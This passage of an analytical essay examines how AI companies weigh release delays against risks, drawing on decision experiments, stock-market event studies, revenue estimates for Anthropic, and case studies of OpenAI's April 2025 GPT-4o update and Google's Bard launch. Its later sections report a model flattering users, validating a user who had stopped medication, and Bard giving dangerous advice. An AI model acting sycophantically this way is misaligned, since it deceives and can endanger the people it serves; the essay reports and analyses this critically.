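The obvious remedy is to put a number on the harm that is easy to compare with the lost sales. A gatekeeper can compare "an expected loss of $700 million" directly with $400 million in lost sales, but would have to multiply first if told of "a 0.7% chance of $100 billion in damage". If the 0.7% is a guess, though, the gatekeeper may trust the $700 million figure too much, for the same reason that they trusted the sales forecast. The promotion experiment suggests a simpler remedy, which is to describe the lost sales in words as well. People in that experiment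 chose much the same way with two verbal descriptions as with two numbers, and the sales forecast is also a guess.

### When a risky decision ends well

Gatekeepers also learn from earlier releases, and people draw the wrong lessons from lucky outcomes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In one version the manager's decisions led to success, in another to failure, and in a third to a near-miss, where only chance prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same for the near-miss as for the success, and lower for the failure.

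Dillon and Tinsley ran further experiments on how people act after learning of near-misses. Students ran the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could be damaged. Everyone received the same data on failures, but one group also received a paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Its members had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, but the same probability felt less dangerous to them.

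A good record justifies some reassurance. If every release carried a 10% chance of disaster, a company would have only a 12% chance of getting through 20 releases without one, so a clean record is strong evidence against a risk that high. But it does little to distinguish between small risks. Suppose a company initially considers risks of 0.4% and 1% per release equally likely. After 20 releases without a disaster, the probability that the risk is 1% falls only from 50% to 47%. A gatekeeper who feels much safer after those releases is far more reassured than the evidence justifies.

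Even that small update is justified only if the next model is as dangerous as the earlier ones. A new model with better hacking skills may carry a risk that none of them did. The update also depends on the company having been able to notice a disaster. It would notice a large cyberattack, but could miss a spread-out harm and count the release as a success.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people take more risk when they see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, and are more careful when they see the same event as a disaster that almost happened. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, staff could have concluded either that the company catches its mistakes in time or that its checks before release had failed. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) includes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin.

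Managers can influence how their organisations interpret near-misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of two decades of problems on NASA's unmanned missions. NASA recognised more of its near-misses when its leaders stressed the importance of safety relative to goals such as efficiency. This evidence comes from a real organisation, but leaders may also stress safety when staff are already worried for other reasons.

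### Whether releasing or delaying counts as the act

Other experiments suggest too much caution. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might kill some children. Anyone who wants as few deaths as possible should accept a vaccine that kills up to nine. In one group of 20 people, the average limit on acceptable vaccine deaths was between five and six, both for their own child and for a law covering all children.

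Ritov and Baron call this *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. People accepted about seven deaths among vaccinated children when the deaths came from flu that the vaccine had failed to prevent. They minded a death less if the vaccine had not caused it. If releasing a model counts as acting, a decision-maker with this bias would hold back some models that would do more good than harm.

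Missing information made people even more cautious. In one version, Ritov and Baron added that the vaccine could kill only a small group of susceptible children, and that no test could identify them. The overall risk stayed the same, but the average limit for one's own child fell from 5.5 to 4.4. It fell to 3.2 when they also explained that a chemical in the body made these children susceptible.

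This may be compatible with the finding by Chang and colleagues that participants gave less weight to whatever lacked a number, because a vague phrase can hide a gap in knowledge that a more explicit one would reveal. A gatekeeper may pass quickly over "very unlikely" but stop at "we had no way to test whether the model can do this". If so, the people who write the risk report can push the decision either way by changing its wording, even if the evidence stays the same.

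Omission bias is real but moderate, and most of Ritov and Baron's participants did not show it. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples, estimated the average effect at 0.45 standard deviations (plausible range 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger when people assigned blame than when they made decisions, and there were some signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb question whether the vaccination studies had found either an omission or a bias.

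For an AI release, it isn't obvious which choice is the omission. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, separated doing nothing from keeping things as they are. In one of their stories, an adviser proposes to switch two investors' shares. One investor says nothing, and the adviser makes the switch. The other objects and keeps the old shares. Both end up worse off, by the same amount, than if they had made the other choice. Of 20 participants, 14 usually expected the investor who objected to feel worse, although that investor had kept the same shares, and 4 usually expected the opposite.

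They then had 50 people choose between pairs of options, and varied which option was already in place and which one would result from doing nothing. When changing which option required action reversed someone's choice, the reversal favoured doing nothing 72% of the time. When changing which option was already in place reversed someone's choice, the reversal favoured keeping things as they were 51% of the time, about what chance would give.

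On paper, OpenAI has to act to release a model, which stays inside the company until the chief executive approves it. In practice, a company may already have announced a date, booked computing power and told its customers, so the release goes ahead unless somebody objects. Omission bias would then favour releasing, and the person who objects is like the investor who refused the switch. Ritov and Baron suggest requiring a decision either way, which could mean that someone has to sign for the decision whether it is to release or to delay.

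Two further results make it doubtful that omission bias holds executives back much. Ritov and Baron report that people in a position of responsibility, such as a chief executive's, can show the opposite bias, a preference for acting. In Ritov and Baron (1995), *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, people judged changing a production process to be better than leaving it alone if they did not know the outcome or knew that the change had improved things. They judged it worse once they learned that the rejected option would have done even better. After an AI release, hardly anyone learns what another month of testing would have achieved.

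The law, by contrast, gives companies that worry about lawsuits a reason to treat releasing a product as riskier than withholding it, even if their executives have no bias. Ritov and Baron point out that American courts make manufacturers pay for harm from products they sell, but not for harm from failing to offer one.

### Racing against another person

All these experiments leave out rivals, who had a large effect in the formal models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in pairs and had each play a company in a technology race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more for that round. The race lasted at least five rounds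 and could end after any round from then on. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

Only players who won or tied the race risked losing everything they had earned in it because of unsafe choices. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. A player who chose it in every round faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Every player could see the current risk on the screen.

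Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. At those rates, a winner had about a 6% chance of losing everything in the first group, 34% in the second and 50% in the third. Participants were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. Participants' choices in an earlier gamble also did not predict who would choose unsafe development.

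Players in this game were told the risk as a number, and it fell entirely on the person who took it. Neither an externality nor a missing measurement can therefore explain the unsafe choices, but fear of losing to the other player might. Fernández Domingos and Han worked out which of four simple strategies are Nash equilibria. Always choosing unsafe development is one when the risk is 10% or 60%. When the risk is 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safely and then copy the other player, and two people who do this never make an unsafe choice. By that standard, much of the unsafe play in the 90% group was a mistake.

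Players responded most clearly to each other. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development roughly doubled when the rival had just done so. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In one version of the analysis, being behind was associated with more unsafe choices when both players had just played safe, but in a nearly identical version the link was not statistically significant. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

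The experiment can't show that competition itself made people reckless, because every participant had a rival. It also didn't test concern for strangers. Its most useful result for release decisions is that participants responded little to the size of a risk even when they were shown the exact figure. If the people who approve AI releases behave similarly, replacing verbal descriptions of risk in a launch memo with percentages might have little effect on their decisions while a rival is close behind.

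*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on similar dilemmas, using 1,535 written scenarios in which two parties each choose between two actions. In one, a defence minister must limit autonomous weapons or push ahead with them while a rival makes the same choice. Each side gains by pushing ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both push ahead than if both hold back. On scenarios with this structure, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action that was best for the two sides together 98% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time. A company that asks a model for advice on a release could get opposite answers depending on which model it asks. The study did not test human gatekeepers, and newer models may behave differently.

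### What people inside companies describe

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. Many said this work began only after bad publicity or other outside pressure, and that their companies' reward systems gave them little credit for it.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into technology products for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The interviewees had trouble getting attention for ethical problems in companies organised around product launches. They also found ethics hard to express in the metrics these companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they depended on, and those who raised problems took a personal risk.

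These accounts fit the claim closely, down to the launch dates and the missing numbers, but they don't show why managers behaved this way. A manager may neglect a concern because it is hard to compare with a sales figure or because their bonus depends on sales, and the person who raised it can't tell which. Interviewees also have reason to remember the arguments they lost, and some of the products they worried about may have been fine. Most of their work concerned problems such as unfair treatment of users, and they spoke before companies had set up formal checks for catastrophic risks that products had to pass before release.

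### From participants to executives

Most of Chang and colleagues' participants spent two or three minutes on a choice and earned less than 50 cents. A chief executive deciding on a release has weeks, expert staff and the authority to ask what "very unlikely" means. Colleagues may also object to a one-sided memo, whereas participants in these experiments decided alone. These differences should reduce simple errors caused by how a choice is presented, although the ten-second pause suggests that a little extra thought doesn't remove them.

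Experience with numbers probably won't protect executives from being swayed by them. In Chang and colleagues' national sample, people who felt comfortable with numbers were the most easily swayed, and executives who have spent their careers reading forecasts are likely to feel comfortable with them. Expertise did not help much in Dillon and Tinsley's study either, where NASA employees rated the lucky manager as generously as students did. The NASA ratings are the only experimental results here from people whose own organisation runs dangerous projects.

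The results on acting and on racing are harder to apply to AI companies. A parent considering a hypothetical vaccine has no duty to launch anything, whereas a chief executive's job is to get products out. Losing the experimental race means missing a £2 prize, but a company that falls behind may lose its best staff and its next round of funding. Executives also choose their work. Someone who joined an AI company out of fear of catastrophe may give vague dangers more weight than an online participant would, and someone who joined to win may give them less. Experiments on people outside these companies can't show which kind of person ends up in charge of release decisions, or how investors treat that person after a delay.

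## What markets charge companies for being late and for doing harm

Researchers use an *event study* to measure how investors react when a company delays a product or sells a harmful one. They use past trading to estimate how the company's share price usually moves with the market, then compare that with how it moves when the news comes out. If a share that normally moves one-for-one with the market falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%, the extra 3% fall is its *abnormal return*, which researchers attribute to the news. This works only if the news surprises investors and nothing else important happens to the company at the same time. The method also measures only what shareholders expect to lose, so it includes harm to other people only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it.

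### The price of being late

*Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997) studied 101 companies that announced they would miss a promised date for a new product. On average the announcement cut a company's market value by 5.25%, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars. The size of the change depended partly on how competitive the industry was.

*Profits Crash When Firms Delay Product Launches* (Georgia Tech, 2007) describes a later study in which Hendricks and Singhal followed the profits of more than 450 companies that delayed products between 1987 and 2003. Over a three-year period around the announcement, the median decline in return on assets, which is profit relative to what a company owns, was 2.7% to 3.4%. The average decline was about twice as large, so some companies did very badly. Hendricks and Singhal concluded that investors were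 right to mark the shares down. A delayed product can lose customers to rivals and has fewer months to sell before it becomes obsolete, and both problems apply to AI models.

But most of these delays were not safety holds. Georgia Tech lists poor management, poor coordination and resource shortages among the causes. A company with those problems would probably have earned less even if it had launched on time, and investors learn about those problems when it announces the delay. The 5.25% therefore probably overstates what a well-run company would lose by holding a model for four more weeks of testing. A safety hold can also worry investors, though, if they conclude that the company can't control what it has built.

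Launching a product brings a much smaller reward. In *Product Introduction Events and Stock Returns*, Grube, Maier and Bijmolt combined 1,089 estimates from 71 studies and found an average stock gain of 0.70%. Most of the reaction came before the event, probably because information leaked or investors guessed what was coming. By launch day the share price already includes most of the product's value, so an executive who watches the price would see a large penalty for being late but little reward for being on time. This fits the claim that delay is the more visible cost, although the two averages come from different sets of companies.

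Other companies may also gain from AI releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) identifies companies whose shares tend to rise when people use more AI. Around releases from the leading developers, these companies' shares beat those of the least exposed companies by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices reduced the gap to 0.9%, and the evidence for that smaller gap was weak. If the gain is real, a delay also costs companies outside the AI industry, and their losses are part of *S*, society's delay cost. But some of the gain could be a transfer from the less exposed companies.

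### The price of doing harm

Harm can affect a company's share price only after people notice it and connect it with the company, which is easier for some failures than for others. Anyone can check a wrong answer, such as the one Google's Bard chatbot gave in its launch publicity in 2023. When a program unfairly denies someone a loan, that person sees only the refusal, and the unfairness becomes visible only when somebody compares thousands of decisions. Privacy leaks fall between these two, since people often learn about a leak only when the company or a journalist tells them.

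Investors might punish wrong answers more than unfair ones because customers pay for accuracy, so an inaccurate product will lose sales while an unfair one may not. A larger penalty for wrong answers therefore wouldn't by itself show that investors respond to how easily victims can trace a harm. A better test would compare failures of the same kind and severity, some of which victims traced within days and others only after years.

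Event studies leave out harm that nobody notices. In the earlier illustration, a chatbot harms 1,200 people a week unnoticed. That harm never becomes public, so the share price doesn't fall and researchers have no event to study. The average penalty for harm that does become public is therefore higher than the average for all harm, perhaps by a lot.

Investors price in some AI harm before it happens. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compared the stock returns of US companies around the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It measured how well each company managed social risks by its ESG rating, a score for environmental, social and governance matters that investors consult. Over the two weeks after the release, companies with low ratings had stock returns 4 percentage points lower than companies with high ratings, after accounting for how much each company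 stood to gain from AI.

Several details suggest that investors were worried about rare, severe losses from AI. The gap was larger among companies with more exposure to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the rating, especially privacy and data security. Options that insure against a steep fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for companies with worse social ratings. Analysts revised their profit forecasts similarly for low-rated and high-rated companies. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher return for holding the riskier shares. A similar gap opened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, raising doubts about how the industry handled safety.

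Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies, so their result is about companies that use AI, not those that build it. The company itself pays for the risks they describe, such as fines, lawsuits and the cost of a data breach. In the symbols used earlier, investors were pricing only *s*, the share of the harm that the company would bear. A market can price that share perfectly and still leave most of an externality in place.

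Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms*, found that AI incidents cost five US financial companies an average of 21.04% of their value. This is the largest penalty in any of the studies, but it also comes from the smallest sample. The average would be the same if one company lost everything and the other four lost about 1% each, so we can learn almost nothing from it about what a typical incident costs, let alone one at an AI developer.

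### What four weeks cost a leading AI company

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what a delay costs in sales. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to the end of September 2026, or about $185 million a day. If revenue has kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47%, it is now about $270 million a day. Even at the lower figure, four weeks of revenue come to $5.2 billion, but a four-week delay costs far less than that because the company keeps selling its older models.

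A company that delays a release risks losing what customers would spend on the new model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites billing data from 70,000 companies that use Ramp credit cards. In July 2026, 8.0% of these companies' spending on Anthropic went to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable widely available model. The ten models in the breakdown account for 63% of the spending. The tenth has 0.7%, so most of the missing 37% is probably money that Ramp could not assign to any model. If that money divides the same way as the rest, Fable 5's share was about 13%.

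A cheaper model may matter more. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, and it accounted for 3.5% of customers' July spending in the last eight days of the month. If customers spent evenly through July, that was about 14% of their spending on those eight days, or 22% with the same correction.

Anthropic would have earned some of this money without the new model, because some customers would have used an older one. The table shows the sales lost in four weeks, at $185 million a day, for different guesses about the share that would have gone elsewhere.

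| Share of revenue that goes to the new model | A quarter of it is lost | Half is lost | All is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Fable 5 in July) | $100 million | $210 million | $410 million |
| 13% (Fable 5, corrected) | $170 million | $340 million | $670 million |
| 22% (Opus 5's first days, corrected) | $280 million | $570 million | $1.1 billion |

The $400 million in the invented case is within this range, and OpenAI's experience gives a similar figure. According to Financial Times figures relayed by Willison, OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a year) rose 35% between the start of July and late August, to more than $40 billion. The July launch of GPT-5.6 contributed to the rise. If it accounted for the whole rise, the model was bringing in about $28 million a day by late August, and four weeks without it would cost about $800 million.

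The profit lost to a delay would be smaller than the lost sales, because a delay also saves Anthropic money on computing power. The company was short of computing power in the third quarter and bought some at high prices on short contracts. Chips that aren't serving a new model can serve an old one or train the next.

These estimates of the cost of delay differ by a factor of more than ten, even though that cost is supposed to be the easy one to state. Anthropic has better data than Ramp, but its forecasters would still have to guess what customers would do without the new model.

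### Whether customers leave and come back

A delay could cost much more if customers leave permanently. Losing 1% of revenue for a year would cost Anthropic about $670 million, as much as losing all of Fable 5's corrected share for four weeks.

Many customers can switch easily. Borri and colleagues analysed data from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to more than 400 models through one connection. Seven in ten accounts used models from at least two providers, and the average account used more than five models. OpenRouter's users are disproportionately developers and other sophisticated users, though, and the service handles only about 2% of the world's AI use. A company that has built its customer service around one model would find switching harder.

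Business customers are at least thinking about switching. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, an amount comparable to the middle of the table. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar said that Anthropic still has to create switching costs by becoming part of how its customers work.

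Other figures suggest that customers stay. Before Anthropic's accounts were public, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, meaning that the previous year's customers were spending 40% more in total, even after accounting for those who left. But retention can be high in a fast-growing market even if customers are disloyal, since a business that moves half its work to a rival may still spend more than it did last year.

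The leading company also changes quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data that Axios cites, and by the summer GPT-5.6 was lifting OpenAI's sales again. Customers who switch this readily can leave a company that is four weeks late, but they can also return when its model arrives. If they do return, the loss lasts about as long as the delay, and being first is worth less than in Qi's example. Large customers that switch slowly are less likely to leave over a short delay, but those that do will take longer to win back.

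### Eighteen days without the newest models

The US government unintentionally tested this on June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

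Anthropic was without its best model for 18 days in the second quarter, with no visible damage to its growth. Revenue grew by 144% that quarter. According to figures that Willison relays, annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

The loss would have been hard to see in any case. If Fable 5 would have earned 8% of revenue in June, as it did in July, Anthropic lost at most about $220 million. That is less than 2% of the $11.6 billion it earned that quarter, when revenue more than doubled.

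Any lasting effect should have shown up in the third quarter, when growth did slow to 47%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) offers other reasons for the slowdown: customers disliked several of Anthropic's recent models, OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and some worried about how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5. Demand may also be weaker in those months. Nobody can say how much of the slowdown, if any, the withdrawal caused, because no similar company lost its models in June and could serve as a comparison.

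The withdrawal was also milder than many delays would be. Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark but had been available for only three days (Constantin, 2026, *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5*), so few businesses could have come to depend on it. Customers could also see that the government was responsible, whereas in a voluntary delay they would know that the company had chosen to make them wait.

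### The share price on November 30

Anthropic made that choice publicly five months later. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they closed up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, gained 1.45%. Subtracting the Nasdaq's gain gives an abnormal return of about 14%, whereas the average in Hendricks and Singhal's study was negative.

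The delay probably explains little of that rise. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. On the Monday, Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement about encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, considers the encryption news the main cause. The security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also rose that day, by 11.9% and 10.1%, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a Korean market report. News about encryption gives investors a reason to buy security companies, but a six-week training delay at Anthropic gives them little reason to.

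According to the same report, the safety measures may have increased trust in Anthropic, and some investors may have bought because the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. Alphabet, which owns Anthropic's rival Google, rose 7.4%. If investors had only expected the delay to send Anthropic's customers to Google, Anthropic's shares should have fallen while Alphabet's rose. Both might have risen if investors thought the whole industry would slow down and compete less fiercely, as Amodei was urging. But AI shares generally rose that day, so this is only a guess.

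The price history is also too short for a proper event study. The shares began trading on November 19 (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), which leaves six sessions before the announcement from which to estimate how they normally move. They were also volatile in that period, dropping 6% before trading opened on their second day (Reuters, *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026) and rising 10.98% on November 27, the last of those sessions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026).

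The rise could therefore hide a penalty for the delay. If the other news would have lifted the shares by 22%, a 5.25% penalty would have left them where they closed. Anthropic also delayed training, which postpones sales only indirectly and by an uncertain amount. Although the delay may still have lowered the share price, the day shows that a chief executive can announce a safety delay without an obvious fall, which may make the next delay easier to propose.

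### What a disaster would cost the owners

At the November 30 close, Anthropic was worth about $1.42 trillion. If people blamed the company for a disaster, its owners would lose a large amount even if no court made it pay damages. The invented case left out this loss because it counted only the damage the company would have to pay for.

In that case, four more weeks of work reduce the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.7% and cost the company $400 million. Waiting is worth it for the owners if the disaster would cost them more than $133 billion, or about 9% of Anthropic's value, because 0.3% of $133 billion is $400 million. A disaster that did $100 billion in damage could easily cost the owners more than $133 billion through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. A company that released the model anyway would be acting against its owners' interests, and misweighing the costs or a badly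 designed bonus would explain that decision better than an externality would.

The answer reverses if the owners lose 5.25% when the company announces a delay, the average loss in Hendricks and Singhal's study. For Anthropic that would be $75 billion, more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Even if a disaster would wipe out the company's entire $1.42 trillion value, cutting the risk by 0.3 percentage points would be worth only $4.3 billion to the owners. A $75 billion loss seems far too high for a four-week safety hold at a company whose customers can return, but no event study of such holds is available to rule it out.

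The owners' interest in waiting also depends on whether anyone would trace the disaster to the company. If there is a one in ten chance that someone would, waiting pays only if a traced disaster would destroy at least 94% of the company's value. An attacker who uses a model to find a software flaw may leave no sign of which model they used. If a harm is spread among a chatbot's users and nobody ever notices it, the owners lose nothing, however valuable the company is.

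## Releases that went ahead despite warnings

People sometimes notice a chatbot's harm within days. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea "has potential". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Four days later, it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a rare public account by an AI company of why it launched a model that some of its own testers had doubts about.

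### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with users. After this update, the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) quotes its reply to a user who said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

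GPT-4o's sycophancy came from its training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users can favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. People who worked on GPT-4o recalled that staff had warned earlier that overusing signals from users could make the model unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025).

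OpenAI checked the update in four ways before launch. Automated tests, which it calls offline evaluations, measured skills such as maths, coding and conversation. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do. Experienced staff did what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", talking with the model to see how it behaved. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those for the old one.

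OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the problem for some time and the company's written rules for its models forbade it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a more specific warning, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. Engineers had built many versions of the update, and one called HH did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate people and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. According to OpenAI, nobody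 explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If the employees are right, the people who approved the launch could have known specifically that sycophancy was the problem.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". It doesn't name who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but Georgetown Law's open questions still include who authorised the release and what results the update had to achieve.

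Waiting would probably have done OpenAI little harm. The company expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it had no public date to miss. Users would have kept the version from late March, and OpenAI would have gone without some extra daily visits while it built a test for sycophancy. OpenAI mentions neither a rival nor a deadline in its explanation. It describes giving a measured benefit more weight than an unmeasured worry, much as participants in Chang and colleagues' experiments favoured whichever attribute was expressed as a number.

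A company is unlikely to admit in an apology that it hurried because of Google, though. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was under great pressure to justify its valuation, and that by April the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success. Competition may therefore have influenced the decision by affecting what OpenAI chose to measure, even if OpenAI wasn't reacting to a rival's launch date.

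Misleading test scores could also explain the launch. People like flattery, so the behaviour that worried the testers probably raised the model's scores in the A/B test. A gatekeeper who gave every cost its proper weight but took those scores at face value would also have launched. In Chang and colleagues' hotel experiment, by contrast, the price and the rating were separate facts, and both were correct. OpenAI needed a test that could distinguish users who were pleased because the answer was good from users who were pleased because it agreed with them. Its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so such a measurement was feasible.

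OpenAI learned of the flattery quickly because anyone could see it in a single answer. It monitored the update over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

That earlier version, known as GG, was also sycophantic, though less so. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI didn't introduce a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

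The return to GG fits the claim about visible and spread-out costs better than the launch of HH does. OpenAI knew about the sycophancy by then and could measure the gains in maths, but it could not see how many people the milder version was hurting. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress in conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for less than a week, so it can hardly account for most of these cases. The count also doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused any of them. The public learned of such cases from reporters and families who sued.

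OpenAI then changed what could block a launch. Until April, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered malicious use, while tests for problems such as hallucination (making things up) and deception had mainly been used to track progress. OpenAI promised to treat those problems, along with unreliability and a bad personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch, based on rough measurements or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

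Under the new rule, testers' objections can succeed without numerical evidence, but somebody still has to decide how much unease is enough. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether OpenAI applies the rule. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The pressure to raise usage continued. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

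### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google's decisions in 2022 and 2023 allow a comparison that OpenAI's do not, because the cost of delay changed suddenly while the technology stayed much the same. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) carries a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Google had done much of the research behind modern chatbots but had no comparable consumer product when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Employees attributed this partly to caution about the technology's power and the ethical questions it raised. Even Google's engineers had trouble getting access to its most advanced models.

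Google also knew that a visible mistake could damage its reputation. In 2015 its Photos service labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas", and three years later the company was still blocking search terms such as "gorilla" because it had not fixed the underlying technology. Postponing its own chatbot had no obvious disadvantage as long as no competitor had a popular one.

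By December 2022, Google could see from ChatGPT what it might lose by delaying. Its leaders declared a "code red" and became willing to take more risk. Employees said the leaders had decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". This is some evidence that concern for its reputation had been holding Google back, since the label would not make the product's answers safer.

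Google already scored products on whether they were ready to release. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the staff who reviewed products against Google's AI principles that they might have to compromise. Child safety would still require a score of 100%, but for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough for a launch. She was proposing to lower the pass mark for a potential harm that Google had already measured, so better measurement alone would not have prevented the change. Google's incentives explain it more easily than a mistake in weighing the harm does, because the estimate of the harm hadn't changed.

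In February 2023 Google published an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, that contained a factual error about a space telescope. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The error hurt nobody. Investors may have been punishing Google for a careless product, but they may also have concluded that it was behind Microsoft, which had presented a chatbot for its search engine the day before the loss. An executive who believed the second explanation would have had even more reason to hurry.

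Google's own staff reported serious mistakes in Bard. One tester called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. One employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it, in a message that reached nearly 7,000 colleagues, many of whom agreed.

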